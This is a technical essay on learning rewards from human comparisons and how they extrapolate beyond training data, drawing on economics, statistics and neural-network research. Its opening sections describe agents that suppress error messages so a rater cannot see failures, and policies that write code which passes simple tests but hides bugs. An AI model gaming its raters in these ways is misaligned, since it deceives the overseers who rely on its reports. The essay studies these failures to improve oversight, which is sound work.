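In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs software and the rater reads the log. The agent can run the installation with error messages switched off, so a failure doesn't show up in the log. When the log shows nothing, the rater cannot tell whether the installation failed or the agent never attempted it. If she usually assumes the agent never attempted it, switching off the messages looks like the best policy. The paper calls this deceptive inflation. It means that the policy looks better than the truly best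 one and that the rater overestimates it by more. The term does not imply intent to deceive.

The opposite problem arises when a suspicious rater assumes from a silent log that the agent skipped an installation that in fact succeeded. Training may then favour a long, detailed log that she would rather not read, because it proves the work was done. The paper calls this overjustification, meaning that the agent reduces the rater's underestimate while lowering the true return. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults relative to any truly best policy that does not also look best.

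A preference model can go wrong beyond its training comparisons even if the behaviours compared in training have no hidden flaws. Suppose each bug lowers a program's score by 1 point, and raters check programs by running a few simple tests. The training programs come from a weak policy, and the tests expose all their bugs. One function subtracts 1 point for each bug ("is good"), and another subtracts 1 point for each bug raters notice ("looks good"). Both functions predict the same choices on the training programs, so both belong to the identified set.

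A more capable policy can write programs that pass the simple tests but fail on unusual inputs. Suppose one program has three bugs that raters miss, and another has a single bug that they notice. The "is good" function scores these programs −3 and −1, so it predicts that raters will choose the second 88% of the time. The "looks good" function scores them 0 and −1, so it predicts that raters will choose the first 73% of the time. Collecting fresh comparisons usually helps when a policy moves away from its training data, but here it makes the problem worse. The same raters will choose the buggier program 73% of the time, and their choices will count as evidence against "is good", the correct function. Only better tests, or correcting for the bugs that raters miss, would help.

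### Whether raters miss more as answers improve

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported an experiment much like this example. They trained a language model to write programs that passed two simple tests, then gave ten students ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised the students' approval by 14.3 percentage points but hardly changed how many programs were correct, and the students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

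These figures are not reliable evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reviewed the original study's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to game. When they corrected one of the experiments, the effect did not appear. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Even if the original result held, it would not show what happens to rater error as answers improve, because it concerns answers that became more convincing without becoming more correct.

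Other recent studies show that raters miss many errors, but they don't show whether raters miss more as answers improve. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If raters of chatbot answers missed errors as often, an answer with one error would look flawless to them more than half the time.

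*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) suggests why better writing might make errors harder to catch. Its evaluators tended to trust fluent, well-structured answers, filling in gaps and explaining away contradictions, and they often skimmed for keywords. But the study doesn't measure how much fluency adds to their error rate.

Raters' choices also depend on the criteria they use. *RubricBench* (2026) had two experienced annotators judge 100 pairs of answers using written criteria. They chose the better answer 92% of the time with criteria written by people, but only 61% of the time with criteria written by a language model, when guessing would give 50%. Preference models trained on these two sets of choices would learn rather different standards of quality, even though the same annotators made both.

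### Correcting for what raters see

If developers know what raters believe when they see each piece of evidence, they can estimate the true return by fitting its average under those beliefs to the raters' choices. Lang and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons then determine the return up to a constant and an "ambiguity", the set of changes to the return that average to zero under every belief the rater might hold. For example, suppose a successful installation leaves the same log whether error messages were on or off, and the rater thinks the two equally likely. Returns of 10 with messages on and 0 with them off produce the same choices as 0 and 10, because both pairs average 5.

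The ambiguity disappears in some tasks, including the one with the suspicious rater. In those tasks, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. The researchers tested the correction with simulated raters in four settings where standard training had failed. It found the best policy in three, but they attributed one of those successes to luck because theory predicted that some ambiguity remained.

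Because nobody can list a rater's beliefs about every possible course of events, Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe behaviours by a limited set of features and assume that the return is a weighted sum of them. A rater applies the same weights to the features she believes are present. Her judgements determine every return if the true feature list for any behaviour can be obtained by adding and subtracting the lists she believes. If she has never noticed a security flaw in any program, her judgements don't constrain the weight on security flaws, and a reward function that favours them can fit those judgements perfectly. Adding one program whose flaw she notices is enough to determine the weight, even if she still misses the flaw in another program.

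This reasoning would settle the example with the buggy programs. Raters noticed bugs in the training programs, so developers could infer from their choices that each bug lowers a program's score by 1 point, and subtract 3 points from the program with three hidden bugs. But developers would have to find those bugs themselves and know that the raters had missed them. Lang and Forré show that developers don't need an exact description of the rater if their features can be translated linearly into the rater's in a way that also preserves her beliefs. They suggest looking for such features inside large AI models but have not tested the idea.

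### When neither behaviour is better

A rater who sees everything may still be unable to choose when one behaviour is faster and the other safer. Developers often discard such cases, as Knox and colleagues did when participants answered "can't tell". *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating "incomparable" as a fourth answer, alongside "better", "worse" and "equally good". It extends the Bradley–Terry model by giving each behaviour a separate score for each objective. A clear preference becomes more likely as the total difference in score grows, and incomparability becomes more likely as the differences on separate objectives diverge.

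If one car is 2 points better than another on speed and 2 points worse on safety, the ordinary formula predicts an even split, as it does for two identical cars. The extended model, with one permitted setting of its constants, predicts that raters will call the first pair incomparable 78% of the time and the identical pair 17% of the time. Distinguishing a trade-off from a tie is likely to matter more for strong behaviours, because a clumsy driver can become both faster and safer, but a policy close to the best attainable can usually gain on one objective only by losing on another.

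Unlimited answers of this kind determine each behaviour's total score. With two objectives, they also determine the separate scores, but not which objective is which or how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of separate scores fit the answers equally well. Drago and colleagues prove that any suitable model with several objectives has a non-convex loss, so the usual training algorithms may stop at a solution that is not the best fit. In their model, every "incomparable" comes from a conflict between objectives, but a rater may also give that answer because she can't see enough to judge.

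## How assumptions about the form of the reward settle new comparisons

The most common way to link the reward of an unjudged behaviour to the rewards of compared ones is to assume that reward is a weighted sum of known features (measurable properties of a behaviour) with unknown weights. Under this assumption, we can work out exactly which new comparisons the old judgements settle, even when the new behaviours are far better than the old ones. We first assume that raters judge by the true reward and never make mistakes.

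### Which comparisons a weighted sum settles

Suppose the reward for a delivery robot's run is $w_1$ for each parcel delivered plus $w_2$ for each unit of battery charge left at the end. In one pair, raters prefer the run with two more parcels and one less unit of charge. The difference in features is $(2, -1)$, so $2w_1 - w_2 \ge 0$, and a unit of charge is worth at most two parcels. In another pair, they prefer the run with one fewer parcel and two more units of charge. That difference is $(-1, 2)$, so a unit of charge is worth at least half a parcel. *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) turns comparisons into linear inequalities in the same way, and warns that inferring an unstated preference requires very strong conditions, such as additive utility.

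A newly trained policy delivers ten more parcels than a rival but finishes with four units less. Four units are worth at most eight parcels, so its run is better under all weights that fit the judgements. If it finished with six units less, the loss could be worth from three to twelve parcels, so the judgements would not settle the comparison. The table gives the difference in reward under three sets of weights that fit both judgements.

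| Weights | $(2,-1)$, judged | $(-1,2)$, judged | $(10,-4)$, new | $(10,-6)$, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0.6)$ | 1.4 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| $(1, 1.9)$ | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 | −1.4 |

The general rule applies to any number of features. Let $d_1, \dots, d_m$ be the judged differences, each written as the preferred behaviour's features minus the other's. Every set of weights that fits the judgements gives a new difference $d$ a reward of at least zero exactly when

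$$d = \lambda_1 d_1 + \dots + \lambda_m d_m \quad \text{with every } \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

If $d$ is such a combination, its reward is the same combination of rewards that are all at least zero, so it is also at least zero. Conversely, if no such combination exists, Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that some weights fit all the judgements but give $d$ a negative reward. Geometrically, the combinations form a cone, and the judgements settle the differences inside it.

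In the example, $(10,-4)$ equals $\tfrac{16}{3}(2,-1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-1,2)$, so it lies in the cone. $(10,-6)$ lies outside it because building it requires multipliers of $\tfrac{14}{3}$ and $-\tfrac{2}{3}$, and a negative multiplier amounts to reversing one of the raters' judgements.

Multiplying a difference by 100 multiplies its $\lambda$s by 100 without changing their signs. The judgements therefore settle $(1000,-400)$ as firmly as $(10,-4)$, but they don't settle $(0.1,-0.06)$, although it is much smaller. Under this assumption, whether the judgements settle a comparison depends only on the direction of the difference, not on its distance from the training data. Mistakes on larger differences do lose more reward, though. If the true weights are $(1, 1.9)$, wrongly preferring the run with $(10,-6)$ loses 1.4 points, and wrongly preferring $(1000,-600)$ loses 140.

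The same arithmetic can expose a false assumption. Suppose raters also clearly prefer a run with one parcel fewer and one unit less, a difference of $(-1,-1)$. The three judged differences add up to zero, so no weights can give all three a positive reward. Either the raters made a mistake or the reward is not a weighted sum of these two features.

If raters' mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, unlimited comparisons reveal the size of each judged difference, so negative multipliers can be used too. For example, if both judged differences are worth 1 point, $(10,-6)$ must be worth $\tfrac{14}{3} - \tfrac{2}{3} = 4$ points. The data then determine the reward of every difference that can be made by adding multiples of the judged differences, whether the multipliers are positive or negative.

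### Features that never varied

Suppose the beginners who supplied the training runs all kept to the path, and the new policy takes a short cut across one flower bed. If we count flower beds crossed as a third feature, the judged differences are $(2,-1,0)$ and $(-1,2,0)$, and the new one is $(10,-4,1)$. Both judged differences have a zero in the third place, so no combination of them can produce the new one, and the comparison is now open. Weights of $(1,1,0)$ put the new run 6 points ahead and weights of $(1,1,-7)$ put it 1 point behind, and both fit every judgement. Allowing negative multipliers doesn't change this, so the comparison stays open even if noisy raters have revealed the exact size of every judged difference.

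The same thing happens if the beginners did cross flower beds but the two runs in each pair always crossed the same number. The result depends on whether a feature varied within the pairs that raters compared.

Another comparison between beginners' runs can close the gap. Suppose raters see two more such runs and prefer the one that delivered two more parcels and crossed one flower bed, a difference of $(2,0,1)$. Since $(10,-4,1) = (2,0,1) + 4\,(2,-1,0)$, the raters' judgements now settle the new comparison, although nobody has seen a run nearly as good as the new policy's.

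Developers can count flower beds once they think of them, but a missing interaction, where the value of one feature depends on another, is harder to notice. Suppose judges preferred two parcels and no charge to one unit of charge and no parcels, and two units of charge and no parcels to one parcel and no charge. No run had both parcels and charge, so the product of the two features was always zero. A policy then delivers eleven parcels and keeps one unit of charge, while a rival delivers one parcel and keeps five units. The difference is still $(10,-4)$, but the products are 11 and 5. Adding the product to the reward with a weight of −2 moves the first policy's run from 6 points ahead to 6 points behind, and the reward fits all the old judgements as well as before.

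*Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) proves in general that once a set of judgements settles a comparison, adding judgements that the same model can fit never unsettles it, but allowing the model more interaction terms can. This is because the models without those terms remain possible, as cases where the terms have zero weight, and the extra terms add other possible models. A developer who leaves out an interaction therefore gets more settled comparisons, but some of them may be wrong.

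### Adding up rewards over time

A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards at each step, so it can itself be a weighted sum. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, write the reward of a state $s$ as $w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists its features. A policy's expected return is then

$$J(\pi) = w \cdot \Phi_\pi, \qquad \Phi_\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big],$$

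where $\Phi_\pi$ is the discounted total of each feature along the way. The cone test applies to these totals, so it can settle a comparison involving a run with thirteen parcels even if no beginner delivered more than three.

Assuming that rewards add up over time restricts which preferences a model can represent. Liu, Chen and Xu (2021), in *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, point out that adding up utilities over stages makes a person neutral to risk over time. For example, suppose one robot has an equal chance of two good days or two bad days, and another always has one good day and one bad day, in random order. Someone who wants above all to avoid two bad days in a row will prefer the second robot. A reward that adds over days can't represent that preference, because it gives both robots the same expected total.

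If raters care about an increasing function of the weighted total, the cone test still ranks individual runs correctly, because such a function preserves their order. But it can misrank policies whose results depend on chance. The problem is more serious if the tenth parcel is worth much less than the first while charge keeps its value. Ten parcels may then not make up for four units of charge, and comparisons between runs with three parcels or fewer cannot reveal this if the decline starts at the fourth.

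Brown and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees a policy $\hat\pi$ will beat the average demonstration even when the weighted sum is only approximately right:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\mathcal{D}) > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the gap in true return between the best policy and the average demonstration. On the right, $\epsilon_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the feature totals of $\hat\pi$ and those of the best policy, when the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and errors of at most 0.01 per state, the last term is 2, so the average demonstration must be more than 2 points below the best policy. Poor demonstrations make the condition easier to meet because they leave more room for improvement. But the error bound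 covers every state, including those that no demonstration reached, and comparisons of the demonstrations provide no such bound unless the reward's form is already known.

### How quickly comparisons narrow the weights

With a weighted sum, each comparison rules out the weights on one side of a plane through the origin. Brown and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the volume of weights that still fit, and calculate that removing $x$ per cent of it takes

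$$k = \log_2 \frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

random constraints. Seven are enough to remove 99%, since $1/2^7$ is less than 1%. This looks like strong support for learning from a handful of rankings, but the proof assumes that each constraint halves whatever the earlier ones left.

That assumption is wrong with two features. Seven lines through a point divide the plane into only 14 sectors, so the sector containing the true weights can't average 1/128 of the plane. With $k$ random lines, that sector averages $1/(k+1)$ of the plane, which is one eighth for seven lines. Reducing the average to 1% takes 99 lines.

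With many features, random constraints are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each one removes almost exactly half of the remaining volume. Volume is still a poor measure of what the comparisons settle. In a preference model with 1,000 features, seven comparisons remove 99% of the volume, but the seven differences span at most seven of the 1,000 dimensions. Any new difference with a component outside those seven dimensions remains unsettled, which includes practically every difference a policy could produce.

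Even with two features, a small volume of possible weights can leave a comparison unsettled. The robot's two judgements leave only about 10% of all directions for the weights, but $(10,-6)$ is still unsettled. Later judgements showing that a unit of charge is worth between 1 and 1.01 parcels would leave less than 0.1% of directions. Gaining 1,005 parcels for a loss of 1,000 units of charge could still be anything from a net gain of 5 parcels to a net loss of 5.

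Comparisons among weak behaviours are also not random. Clumsy beginners tend to differ in overall competence, so the better run often has both more parcels and more charge. Suppose every judged difference lies somewhere between the directions $(3,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Then at least 43% of directions for the weights will fit all the comparisons, however many raters make. Weights of $(1,1)$ and $(1,3)$ both fit, but they lead to opposite preferences when the difference is $(10,-4)$. Such data show that more of both parcels and charge is better, but not how to trade one for the other, which is what a skilled policy mostly has to do.

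Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random constraints is infeasible in practice. Their algorithm, D-REX, instead adds noise to a copied policy to generate varied runs that it can rank automatically.

### Features with unknown increasing values

Robust ordinal regression, a method from decision analysis, drops the assumption that the tenth parcel is worth as much as the first. It still adds up the value of each feature, but assumes only that more of a feature is never worse. *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2024) describes how the method keeps every value function compatible with a person's stated preferences. One option is "necessarily" preferred to another if all these functions rank it at least as high, and "possibly" preferred if at least one does. A comparison is open when at least one function ranks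 the first option strictly higher and at least one other ranks the second strictly higher.

Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps*, use Farkas' lemma to prove a cone test for necessary preference. They express each judged difference as steps between the levels of each feature that appear in the comparisons, and they also include every upward step in the cone.

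Their example is a choice of office. The comparisons involve two levels of each feature: a commute of 15 or 50 minutes, a gym or none, 400 or 200 square metres, and a cost of €5,000 or €12,000. The client's judgements establish three facts:

1. The short commute and the large size are together worth at least as much as the gym and the low cost.
2. The low cost is worth at least as much as the gym and the large size together.
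3. The gym and the large size are together worth at least as much as the short commute.

Office X is 45 minutes away, has no gym, measures 450 square metres and costs €5,000. Office Y is 15 minutes away, has a gym, measures 180 square metres and costs €12,500. X is necessarily preferred if its lower cost and larger size are worth at least as much as Y's gym and shorter commute. Adding the inequality from the first judgement to twice the inequality from each of the others shows that they are.

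Two of X's figures and two of Y's fall between or beyond the compared levels. Belahcene and colleagues round against X, the option they hope to show is better, so its 450 square metres count as 400 and its 45 minutes as 50. Even 4,000 square metres would count as 400. If Y were only 5 minutes away, no judgements at these levels could show that X is necessarily better, because the ten minutes Y saves beyond the compared range might be worth any amount.

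When a new behaviour goes beyond the compared levels on some feature, comparisons can show that it is at least as good as an old behaviour if this would be true even without the excess. They can never show that the old behaviour is at least as good, because the excess might be worth enough to outweigh any faults. The robot's thirteen parcels would count as three, the most any beginner delivered, so whether they justify using more charge depends on what raters think of three parcels.

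### Concave utilities and mixtures

We can also assume that each extra parcel is worth no more than the one before, which makes utility a concave function of the number of parcels. Suppose raters are indifferent between two parcels for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of three parcels and a 20% chance of none. If we set the utility of no parcels to 0 and of two parcels to 2, three parcels are worth 2.5. The third parcel adds 0.5, so each later one adds between 0 and 0.5, and ten parcels are worth between 2.5 and 6.

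Preference robust optimisation chooses the option whose worst-case expected utility is highest, over all utility functions that fit the judgements and the assumptions:

$$\max_{z} \; \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}[u(\text{outcome of } z)].$$

Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, set out this approach for people who, for instance, prefer certain lotteries to others and dislike risk. In the parcel example, one policy always delivers three parcels, for a utility of 2.5. Another delivers ten parcels with 90% probability and two parcels otherwise, for an expected utility between 2.45 and 5.6. The worst-case rule picks the first policy because it adds no utility for parcels beyond the third.

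Other versions of the method do not change this. Wang adds a limit on how steeply utility may rise, which lowers the upper end of the range but not the lower end. To credit a better outcome with a minimum gain, developers would have to assume that utility keeps rising at a minimum rate. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) fixes the worst and best outcomes in advance and gives them utilities of 0 and 1. This sets the unit of measurement, but if the best outcome lies above everything people compared, its utility of 1 is not evidence of how much better it is.

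In *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions* (2018), Haskell, Huang and Xu replace concavity with the weaker assumption that a mixture of two options is at least as good as the worse of them. They score an option by its smallest advantage over a benchmark across all the functions that fit the comparisons. Measuring from a benchmark is sensible because comparisons provide no absolute zero.

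Economists call preferences with this property convex, and convexity rules out improvements more readily than it establishes them. If bread with 15 grams of salt is worse than bread with 10, then bread with 20 grams is no better than bread with 15, because otherwise the 15-gram loaf would be worse than both loaves it lies between, which convexity doesn't allow. But if the 15-gram loaf is better than the 10-gram one, the 20-gram loaf could be better or worse than both. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, give an exact condition for when a set of judgements settles a comparison under convexity alone. Their condition implies that these judgements can never show that a behaviour nobody compared is strictly better than the best one compared.

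Convexity can also be hard to test. Quah and Tang studied 103 people who each chose between lotteries in 37 pairs. They first assumed only that people prefer any lottery with a better chance of reaching every amount. The choices of 100 people fitted some preference ordering that met this assumption, and the same 100 fitted a convex one, so the data gave no reason to doubt convexity but hardly tested it. When Quah and Tang also assumed that people dislike risk, and ignored up to one choice per person, the choices of 46 people fitted some ordering, but only 34 fitted a convex one.

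### Predicting purchases at new prices

Economists face a similar problem when they predict what people will buy at new prices. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to forecast demand without assuming a formula for people's preferences. The main assumption is that choices are consistent. If someone buys one basket when they could have afforded another, they prefer the first, and these preferences never form a cycle.

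Suppose a household can buy food and clothes. When both cost £1 a unit, it spends £10 on 6 units of food and 4 of clothes. When food costs £3 and clothes still cost £1, it spends £21 on 5 units of food and 6 of clothes. Now suppose food costs £2 and the household has £16 to spend. Either of the old baskets would cost exactly £16. If it now chose more than 6 units of food, the new basket would have cost less than £10 at the first prices, so the household could have bought it then and turned it down. By the same reasoning at the second prices, it will not buy fewer than 5 units, so it will buy between 5 and 6 units of food.

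Without the observation at £3, the answer could lie anywhere between 0 and 6. Consistency gives a narrow range when there are observed prices on both sides of the new one, but it gives only one end of the range when the new price lies beyond all the observed prices.

Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2005), in *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses*, found the same thing in British survey data on 40,731 couples with children and a car, from 1975 to 1999. They estimated how purchases change with a household's budget in each year, which let them pick the most informative budget from each year for every prediction. They varied the price of food by up to 10% either way. The bounds on food purchases were tight where the new prices lay among many observed ones. The bounds widened so much outside the observed range that they could not rule out households buying no food after a price rise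 of more than 5%.

The bounds were also wider for households with larger budgets. A 1% cut in the price of food would raise purchases by 0 to 1.02% for households at the 25th percentile of budgets, and by 0 to 3.05% for those at the 75th percentile.

An additional year of data narrowed the bounds only if its budget line passed through the range of purchases still possible. Blundell and colleagues construct one case in which new prices arbitrarily close to the target prices don't narrow the bounds, and another in which distant prices do. As in the cone test, a new observation can be useful without being near the case of interest.

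The assumption of consistent choices can be partly tested, and it failed when tested over the whole period. To make the early purchases consistent with the later ones, the researchers had to raise food purchases at the start of the period by about 15%, and the adjustment shrank almost to nothing by 1980. They interpreted this as a gradual shift in tastes away from food. Tests on the data from 1980 onwards did not reject consistency. A preference model fitted to several years of comparisons also assumes that raters' standards stayed the same over those years.

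## Bounding rewards outside the data, and what neural networks assume there

Developers often know too little about a reward to write it as a weighted sum, or even as a sum of separate features. They can still bound the reward of an unfamiliar behaviour if they assume the reward changes no faster outside the data than inside.

### Limits on the slope

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, define extrapolation as any statistical conclusion about a function at inputs outside the support of the data. For a preference model, the function is the true reward and the inputs are behaviours. Every such conclusion needs an assumption, and they sort the usual ones into three families. Parametric assumptions give the function a formula that holds everywhere, such as a weighted sum. Functional assumptions give it a property that holds everywhere, such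 as always rising or repeating at regular intervals. Mechanistic assumptions describe the process behind the data, as when engineers calculate the energy a rocket needs from a law of physics and a laboratory measurement of gravity. Preference models mostly have to rely on the first two families, because nobody has a comparable law for what people value.

Pfister and Bühlmann's own assumption is a functional one. They assume that the function is nowhere steeper or flatter than it is somewhere inside the data. With a single feature $x$, let $m$ and $M$ be the lowest and highest slopes of the reward $r$ inside the data, and let $b$ be the upper edge of the data. For any $x$ beyond $b$, the mean value theorem says that $r(x) - r(b)$ equals the distance $x - b$ times the slope at some point in between. That slope lies between $m$ and $M$, so

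$$r(b) + m(x-b) \;\le\; r(x) \;\le\; r(b) + M(x-b).$$

With several features, the slopes depend on the direction of travel, and the method starts from whichever data point gives the tightest limit.

Suppose raters have compared runs of the delivery robot at speeds from 0 to 1 metre per second. The reward at 1 m/s is 1, and within the data each extra metre per second adds between 0.5 and 2 points. A new policy drives at 3 m/s, 2 m/s beyond the data. If the same range holds there, its reward is at least $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$ and at most $1 + 2 \times 2 = 5$. The new policy is therefore better than the best compared run by 1 to 4 points.

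Now suppose the slope dips to −0.2 at one point in the data, perhaps at a very low speed. The lower limit at 3 m/s becomes $1 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0.6$, so the reward there lies between 0.6 and 5. Even a small dip far from the edge of the data therefore removes the guarantee that faster is better.

The interval's width is $(M-m)(x-b)$, so it depends on how much the slope varies as well as on distance. If the slope is the same throughout the data, the width is zero however far away the new behaviour is. Pfister and Bühlmann therefore propose measuring extrapolation by this width, relative to the noise in the data, instead of by distance. In their simulations, half the test points lay outside the data. Measuring by distance identified only the points inside the data as safe to predict, while measuring by width also identified about half of those outside.

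They also prove that the midpoint of the interval is the prediction with the smallest worst-case squared error. But the midpoint would be a poor score to optimise. With slopes between −0.2 and 2, it keeps rising by 0.9 points for each extra metre per second, so a policy trained on midpoints would drive as fast as it could, even though the data don't show whether faster is better.

### A reward that peaks just past the data

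Let the robot's true reward be $r(x) = -0.25 + 2x - 0.75x^2$. Between 0 and 1 m/s its slope falls steadily from 2 to 0.5, and its value at 1 m/s is 1, so it matches the original example exactly. But the reward peaks at about 1.3 m/s, because the robot starts to drop parcels, and falls to −1 at 3 m/s, where the slope limits gave a range of 2 to 5.

Comparisons of runs at up to 1 m/s can't reveal the mistake, because a reward that continues past 1 m/s in a straight line with slope 0.5 fits them equally well. That reward satisfies the assumption and reaches 2 at 3 m/s.

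Because the slope falls within the data, one could instead assume that it keeps changing at a rate seen there, which Pfister and Bühlmann's method also allows. In the example, the slope changes by −1.5 for each metre per second throughout the data, so the prediction at 3 m/s is a single number, −1. This is right if the reward peaks but wrong if it continues in a straight line. The table applies four assumptions to the same data.

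| Assumption about the reward beyond 1 m/s | Reward at 3 m/s |
|---|---|
| It never changes by more than 2 points per m/s, up or down | −3 to 5 |
| It keeps rising | Anything above 1 |
| Its slope stays within the range seen in the data | 2 to 5 |
| Its slope keeps changing at a rate seen in the data | −1 |

The slope limits also need a scale, but if raters never made mistakes, their choices here would reveal only an order. If faster runs are always better, the reward could be the speed or its square. The speed has a slope of 1 everywhere, so the limits put the reward at 3 m/s at exactly 3. The square has slopes from 0 to 2 within the data, so the limits put it between 1 and 5. All reward functions with this order have only the sign of the slope in common, so without a scale we could assume only that a rising reward keeps rising. The limits therefore depend on the scale that the Bradley–Terry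 formula supplies, and they are wrong if the formula is wrong.

Pfister and Bühlmann tested their method on two real datasets, predicting the mass of a tree's foliage from the area of its crown, and the age of abalones (a kind of shellfish) from measurements such as length. They cut each dataset into eight slices by size and left out one slice at a time. The 80% intervals from standard methods contained far fewer than 80% of outcomes in some of the left-out slices. Intervals widened by the slope limits avoided this, but were sometimes wider than necessary. These results are encouraging but limited, because six of the eight slices had data on both sides, whereas a behaviour better than all those compared has data on only one. Pfister and Bühlmann write that guarantees for extrapolation must rest on "uncheckable conditions".

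### Using noise or addition instead

Some methods get information about the region beyond the data from noise. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, contrast two places where noise can enter. Statisticians usually add it to the outcome, as in $Y = g(X) + \eta$. Shen and Meinshausen consider noise that shifts the input first:

$$Y = g(X + \eta).$$

If a robot with its speed set to 1 m/s actually travels at anything from 0.7 to 1.3, the spread of its results contains information about speeds up to 1.3. Shen and Meinshausen prove that if $g$ is curved and always rises, fitting the whole distribution of outcomes rather than just the average recovers $g$ as far past the edge of the training data as the noise reaches, so more noise allows more extrapolation. They trained the method on the lowest quarter of readings for one air pollutant and used it to predict another. It predicted well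 for some distance past the edge, then became less accurate. Ordinary regression with the same networks gave very different predictions from one training run to the next.

Preference models can't easily use engression because their noise is added after the reward function, not to its input. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same probabilities as a rater who adds a random error to each reward and picks the higher total. Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with noise of this kind, knowing that the function is increasing puts no upper limit on its values outside the data. Engression would help if the log recorded 1 m/s for a run that raters had watched at 1.3 m/s, but then raters would already have judged the faster run.

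Addition helps with unfamiliar combinations of familiar features, like the seeded sourdough in the baking contest. If a plain loaf scores 1 point, a seeded loaf 2 and a sourdough 3, and the features' effects add, the seeded sourdough scores $2 + 3 - 1 = 4$. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) derives the general rule, in which a new combination's score is a weighted sum of the scores of old ones. It also cites a condition for when this works with two features, based on a graph with a dot for each value of each feature and a line between any two values that occur together in the data. If the lines connect all the dots into one piece, the data determine the score of every combination. If all the seeded loaves used ordinary yeast and all the unseeded ones were sourdough, the graph would have two pieces, and the seeded sourdough could have any score.

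Dong and Ma (2022) give that condition in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* and also prove a version for general features. A sum of arbitrary functions, one for each feature, extrapolates to new combinations of features if each feature's distribution stays roughly the same and no feature is close to a weighted sum of the others. Dong and Ma note that even a two-layer neural network has no such guarantee without further assumptions.

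Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, allow features to interact, for example when predicting the effect of two drugs together from trials of each drug alone. Their proof again requires noise that enters before the curved function, and it covers only doses within the range tested for each drug. Additive models are also limited to the tested range of each feature, and the robot's speed of 3 m/s is outside that range. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) handles such cases by limiting the slope of each function in the sum. If the new policy changes only the speed, only the speed contributes to the uncertainty.

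### How neural networks continue past the data

Most preference models are neural networks, and their developers seldom state any assumption about behaviours outside the data, so the network's design and training act as an implicit one. Researchers have studied what that implicit assumption is, but on data with numerical or categorical labels instead of comparisons.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, 2020) studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, so the network computes a function made of straight pieces. They found that outside the training data, the output becomes almost exactly a straight line along any direction from the origin, often very close to the edge of the data. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks. The networks failed to extrapolate squares, square roots and cosines. For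 the robot with the peaked reward, a ReLU network would probably continue at a slope of about 0.5 and give a score near 2, although the true reward is −1.

More data inside the training range doesn't fix a network's predictions outside it. In an example from *Exactness at Inference* (2026), ReLU networks, which fit curves with straight pieces, learned $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Extra training points cut the error in that range almost tenfold by improving where the pieces joined. Outside the range, the networks have no data for fitting another joint, so the last piece continues indefinitely.

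Even when the true function is a weighted sum, a ReLU network may get it wrong outside its training data. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer network recovers the function if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. Their networks made much larger errors when one feature never varied or when some features took only positive values. Ordinary linear regression also needs every feature to vary, but it doesn't need values of both signs. Comparisons that are enough to fit a weighted sum may not be enough for a network, because the network can also represent many other functions.

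Networks with layer normalisation extrapolate differently. This layer rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, and the transformers used as language models include it or a close variant. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that one such layer in an infinitely wide network keeps the expected output within a finite limit for every input. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In their tests, small networks without the layer continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it soon levelled off. The result depends on how training proceeds, since they also show that a network with the layer can fit the data equally well and still give arbitrarily large outputs.

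A limit on the score prevents absurdly high values but doesn't make the score correct. If the robot's score levels off at about 1, all the faster runs get nearly the same score, whether their true reward is 5 or −1.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a third pattern in networks that process images or text. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted towards the best constant guess, the single prediction that would do best across all the training data. The pattern held fairly consistently across eight datasets. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the network's built-in constants.

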